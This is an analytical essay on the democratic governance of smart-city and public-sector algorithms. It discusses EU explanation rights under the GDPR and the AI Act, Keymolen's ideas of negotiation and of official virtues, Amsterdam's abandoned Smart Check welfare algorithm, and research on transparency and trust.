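Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions, for example where a law authorises such decisions. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company that calculates a score can say it made no decision, while the body that uses the score can say a person made it.

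The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A score itself falls under the rule if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give somebody a contract, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The same reasoning would probably apply to a contractor that scores benefit applicants for a municipality.

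In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what a company must tell a person about an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too poor. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, and it may be appropriate to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

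This is close to what Jongepier and Keymolen ask for, since the explanation is meant to let people understand and challenge a decision. It also partly answers the 2019 complaint about secrecy, because a company can no longer end the discussion by saying its method is confidential.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions not made solely by automated means. A person can use this right when a public body or company bases a decision on a "high-risk" AI system and the decision seriously affects her. The body or company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include deciding who receives public benefits and certain kinds of police work. Public bodies that use such systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, assign competent people to oversee the systems, inform those affected and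 register their use in an EU database.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. High-risk rules for fields such as employment, education and access to essential services now start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Public authorities can have until 2 August 2030 for older systems, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

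It is less clear whether the right to explanation already applies. The right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and a note by the law firm Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), points out that the amendment changed only the dates it specifically addresses. On that reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems, including the duty to keep records of how they operate, have yet to start. A resident who invokes the right before December 2027 may have to argue that it applies, and the city may lack the records needed to explain its decision.

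Even when all these rules apply, they will mainly help people who have received a decision. They do not open a city's contracts to the public, end its dependence on a supplier or set its priorities. If Quayside had been in Europe, they would not have given its neighbours a vote. They also do little about decisions that do not single anyone out. If a city uses counts of passing phones to send more patrols to one square, the decision affects everyone who spends time there, but none of them could demand an explanation under Article 22 or the AI Act.

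## Negotiation and the duties of officials

Even if the people who use a square could demand an explanation for the extra patrols there, they would get it after the city had made its decision. Keymolen and Voorwinden want residents to take part in the decision. They call this negotiation, which they define as the ability of citizens, as a political community, to settle the city's conflicts themselves.

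### What negotiation requires

Researchers who study technology and society already used the word "negotiation" to describe how different groups shape a technology and give it meaning. *Can we negotiate?* uses it for talks that ought to take place among citizens, and between citizens and the municipality, throughout the life of a system. Cities do negotiate over technology, but often with companies.

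A consultation on where to put cameras in a park lets residents suggest locations. In a negotiation, they could also ask for better lighting instead of cameras.

The authors draw on the ancient Athenian idea of citizenship, which combined a legal status with helping to govern and defend the city, although the Athenians excluded women and slaves. They also cite the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who called in 1968 for a "right to the city". On this view, people should be able to shape the city that affects their lives.

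Negotiation has three conditions. The first is "re-subjectivation", which reverses the de-subjectivation the authors criticise. It requires a municipality to look past the data doubles to the people its policies affect, and to accept that these people can speak for themselves or through their own organisations.

The second is transparency, on three levels. A city must show the technology, how it works and for whom it works. For a sensor that counts phones, this could mean a sign on the street, an account of what the software records, and a list of everyone who uses the figures. The authors welcome the open software of Barcelona and Amsterdam, but point out that publishing code does not show people that data is being collected or who has access to it.

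The last condition is vulnerability. Everyone involved has to be open about what they stand to gain or lose. A shopkeeper may want visitor figures, but collecting them takes away some of a passer-by's privacy. The city must also accept that it can't measure and control everything. The authors conclude that citizens have a right to solve conflicts without technology, so neighbours kept awake by a bar could agree on closing times with its owner instead of accepting noise sensors.

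### Who could make a city negotiate?

The article names no procedure, legal right or institution that would force a municipality to do any of this, nor does it specify who would take part or what would happen if they failed to agree. This is a serious gap, because negotiators need something the other side wants or some power to block a deal. A technology company can withhold its money or its product, but residents whose phones already supply the data have little to withhold. In Toronto, residents gained influence mainly by campaigning in public.

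The authors concede part of this. They leave out how cities settle conflicts, say that negotiation needs more work, and describe it as a "guiding principle" that is not meant to "fix or neutralise" the problems of smart cities. The principle is useful for judging what a city does, since a consultation that excludes the option of having no system plainly fails it, but a municipality faces no consequences for ignoring it.

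### Modesty and boldness

Keymolen's later work pays more attention to government officials. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls public administration that relies on data analysis to inform or automate decisions "New Public Analytics". In a reply to Yeung in *New Public Analytics*, Keymolen (2023) asked why officials find such systems attractive and how they should behave when they use them.

Yeung had attributed the appeal of data systems to better technology and its commercial success. Keymolen adds a cause from Plessner, who held that human beings are "artificial by nature" because they must construct their lives with everything from clothes to smart devices. She applies this idea to government. Data systems are appealing because they promise to make an uncertain future predictable, so the appeal would remain even if companies stopped promoting them. This may explain why officials are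 receptive, but a trait all human beings share cannot explain why one city buys a system and another does not.

Technology also changes what people set out to do. Self-driving cars need different infrastructure, so a city that welcomes them is also agreeing to redesign its streets. Technology changes what government can see, too. Keymolen describes an app for reporting damaged roads. Fewer reports came from parts of the city with fewer smartphone users, and road maintenance there fell behind. An official who looked only at the reports would have thought those roads were in good condition.

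Yeung wanted to help lawyers hold such systems to account. Keymolen agrees that strong law and oversight are necessary but argues that they are not enough, because officials and contractors still make choices within the law. For example, an official can fill in a required assessment mechanically or use it to find out whom the system could harm.

Keymolen therefore turns to virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with what makes a good person. Aristotle placed each virtue between two vices and thought that people acquire virtues through practice. Keymolen proposes two virtues for officials, modesty and boldness. Modesty means remembering that data shows only part of reality, listening to critics, and accepting that some problems need a different kind of answer. Boldness means getting involved while a system is still being designed, treating its design as a political matter,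 and telling superiors when the system does harm. With the road app, a modest official would ask which streets were missing from the reports, and a bold one would insist on sending inspectors to those streets.

Keymolen calls the combination of modesty and boldness "paradoxical leadership" and presents it as a first sketch. The sketch gives officials little guidance on when each is appropriate. An official may defer to the supplier if she is too modest about her own judgement, or push through a bad system if she is bold.

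### Officials under pressure

Virtues cannot bind an official as a rule can. An official who keeps quiet about a faulty system may break no law, and speaking up may damage her career. Keymolen partly anticipates this problem. She writes that officials can only act well if they know what happens inside the system, and that they can speak up more easily if the law protects whistleblowers. She also wants the law to require government to listen to citizens, for instance through continuous public consultation and accessible personal contact. This begins to fill the gap in the 2019 article, although a duty to consult is weaker than a duty to negotiate.

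Evidence from Rotterdam suggests that these conditions matter more than character. For her doctoral thesis, *The Digital Welfare State* (2026), Kersing studied the city's welfare department through interviews, observation and documents. A new data dashboard encouraged job coaches to manage their caseloads efficiently, which alienated those who valued personal contact with clients. Colleagues who were good with data gained influence. Local politicians often said they lacked the time and knowledge to engage with digitalisation. Officials questioned the dashboard's norms and citizens resisted requests for data, but this rarely led to meaningful change. Kersing studied mainly one city, so her findings may not hold everywhere.

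Keymolen relied less on individual character in her inaugural lecture in April 2024. According to Tilburg University's *Regulation of technology calls for a different view of humans*, she argued that regulation assumes that people control their own data, and that this assumption is false. People accept cookies without reading the terms. Engineers are asked to make fairness programmable, and officials who check an algorithm for discrimination may still have no answer for someone who fits none of its categories.

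She concluded that technology will never fit people perfectly, so governments must prepare for failure by arranging alternatives, checks and balances, and exit strategies. For example, a welfare office could keep a desk for people who can't use the website, and a city could decide in advance what results would make it switch a system off. Such arrangements work even when the official in charge is neither modest nor bold, but someone still has to insist on them.

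Keymolen then edited *Public Governance and Emerging Technologies* (2025) with Goossens and Stanojević. The book concludes that success depends largely on the choices of public administrators, lawmakers, regulators and technology companies, who should put the citizen's perspective first. Its introduction, *Governance by technology, governance of technology* (Stanojević, Goossens and Keymolen, 2025), likewise describes public values and trust as ideals that should guide legislation and public governance. This is a weaker demand than the 2019 article's, because a lawmaker can take the citizen's perspective without giving citizens any part in the decision.

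### Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair algorithm for checking welfare applications is a good test of these remedies, because the city did much of what Keymolen recommends. It also had a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which could object.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit them at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the real errors, save 2.4 million euros a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

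Officials had reason to be careful, because a national algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and used it to score applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

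In the autumn of 2021, the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and people who represented their interests. The members won changes, including fewer variables and the removal of age. But they objected to the project itself, and in March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The project's later manager, Paul de Koning, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

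The city continued, and in its first tests the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Human caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch people. They also wrongly flagged women more often than men.

Whether such a model counts as fair depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original version:

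| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first measure and against Dutch applicants on the second. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another. The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice was defensible, but it was also a decision about who should bear a burden, which is what Keymolen and Voorwinden mean by a conflict.

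To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. For cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others, and it did the reverse for the rest. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the live pilot ran from June to August 2023. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and the model was biased again, this time in the other direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Some of the team wanted another year to improve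 it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city put the cost at roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The officials were modest enough to test the model and publish its workings, and Groot Wassink was willing to stop it. The city had an exit strategy in practice, because caseworkers could take over again. The city still failed the 2019 article's test of negotiation, because recipients could influence how the model worked but not whether the city used it. They therefore lacked the right to a solution without technology.

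This does not prove that the Participation Council should have had a veto. The project's measurements had revealed bias in caseworkers' decisions, and the city went back to those caseworkers. The Participation Council also represented one side of the conflict, while other residents had an interest in how the city spends its money. The elected city council could have weighed both interests. But Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, told the Pulitzer Center that councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, and that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

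A random group of residents could not easily have spoken for the applicants either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow human decision on benefits and a faster AI decision with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust in it even when paid for accurate guesses.

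The case also complicates the objection that no right or body exists to make a city negotiate, because Dutch law already requires municipalities to let people on welfare give early advice on policies that affect them. In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that the system did not work properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city executive appoints the members of the successor council. Former members of the old council cannot join, which the city says gives other people a turn. The executive must expressly weigh the new council's advice if it arrives on time, but does not have to follow it.

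### Ethics committees and registers

Utrecht University's *Ethics Committee for the Smart City* reports that in 2020 Enschede set up the first official municipal committee to give ethical advice on technology, and that at least eleven Dutch municipalities now have one. The committees differ in their powers and in whether their members are outside experts, citizens or officials. Their effectiveness has not yet been established, and the report recommends investigating it. Keymolen has a stake in such work as an adviser to Eindhoven.

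A committee of experts can question a supplier's claims better than most residents can, but it does not give residents a voice. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad, for example, consists of academics. The questions a city asks also matter. In *Inzet AI-assistent voor gespreksverslaglegging wijkteams Amersfoort* (2025), the ethics group Klankbordgroep Digitale Ethiek considers an AI assistant that would write up conversations between neighbourhood care teams and their clients. The municipality of Amersfoort first asked how to give residents enough trust to consent, and then asked about unwanted effects. The second question should be answered first, because the answer determines whether residents have good reason to consent.

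Algorithm registers, public lists of the algorithms that government uses, address the second condition of negotiation. According to Leiden University's *How smart cities gain legitimacy and trust*, The Hague had entered all 26 of its algorithms in the national register by 2023, with their purposes and the data they use. The descriptions are not always in plain language.

An entry can also mislead. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page on Smart Check was last changed in September 2025, nearly two years after the city ended the pilot. It marks the model as out of use but still states that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. It gives none of the pilot's results. Similarly, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, which advises city staff, praises the Participation Council's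 "valuable input" on Smart Check but leaves out that the council asked the city to stop.

### Does openness raise trust?

There is only weak evidence that openness makes residents trust their city more, though cities often hope it does. In *Open government and public trust*, Witkam (2024) studied how Dutch municipalities value homes for taxation. Her survey found no correlation between a municipality's transparency measures and its taxpayers' trust, although people who perceived their municipality as transparent trusted it more.

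Focus groups suggested two reasons. First, many people never used the information, and fewer than half of those surveyed had downloaded their free valuation report. Some already trusted the municipality and saw no need to check, while others expected it to bring the information to them. Second, those who did look were sometimes disappointed. One woman found a photograph of the wrong house in her records every year and began to doubt the rest. People with little trust wanted to check decisions in great detail, and trusted the municipality even less when they could not.

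Bram Klievink, a professor of digitalisation at Leiden, similarly told Leiden University that openness about data has "at most a small effect" on trust. He advises governments to keep asking themselves whether they are trustworthy. Checking this is a better reason for transparency than hoping to win trust. The woman with the wrong photograph trusted her municipality less because she had found a real mistake, and on Keymolen's account people should respond to evidence about trustworthiness in this way.

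Giving people control over their data may do more. *Is everything under control?* reports an online experiment with 402 Flemish adults, who read about an imaginary government platform for exchanging data. One group read about a project that would give citizens control and saw a list of the data involved, which included criminal records and benefits. Another group chose what to share in an exercise. The last group read the text about control and did the exercise.

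People who only received information trusted the platform least. People who did the exercise trusted it more, with no significant difference between those who also received information and those who didn't. But the group that received information and did the exercise had the most concerns about government data projects. Among people who distrusted government beforehand, the combination led to more trust in the platform than either part alone.

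High trust alongside high concern fits Keymolen's view that people who trust still recognise what could go wrong. The experiment is modest evidence, though. The differences between the groups accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in trust, and every group received at least the exercise or the information about control, so the results do not show how much trust people would have had with neither. The control was also simulated, so a platform that let people tick boxes and then ignored their choices could have produced the same trust, at least until people discovered this.
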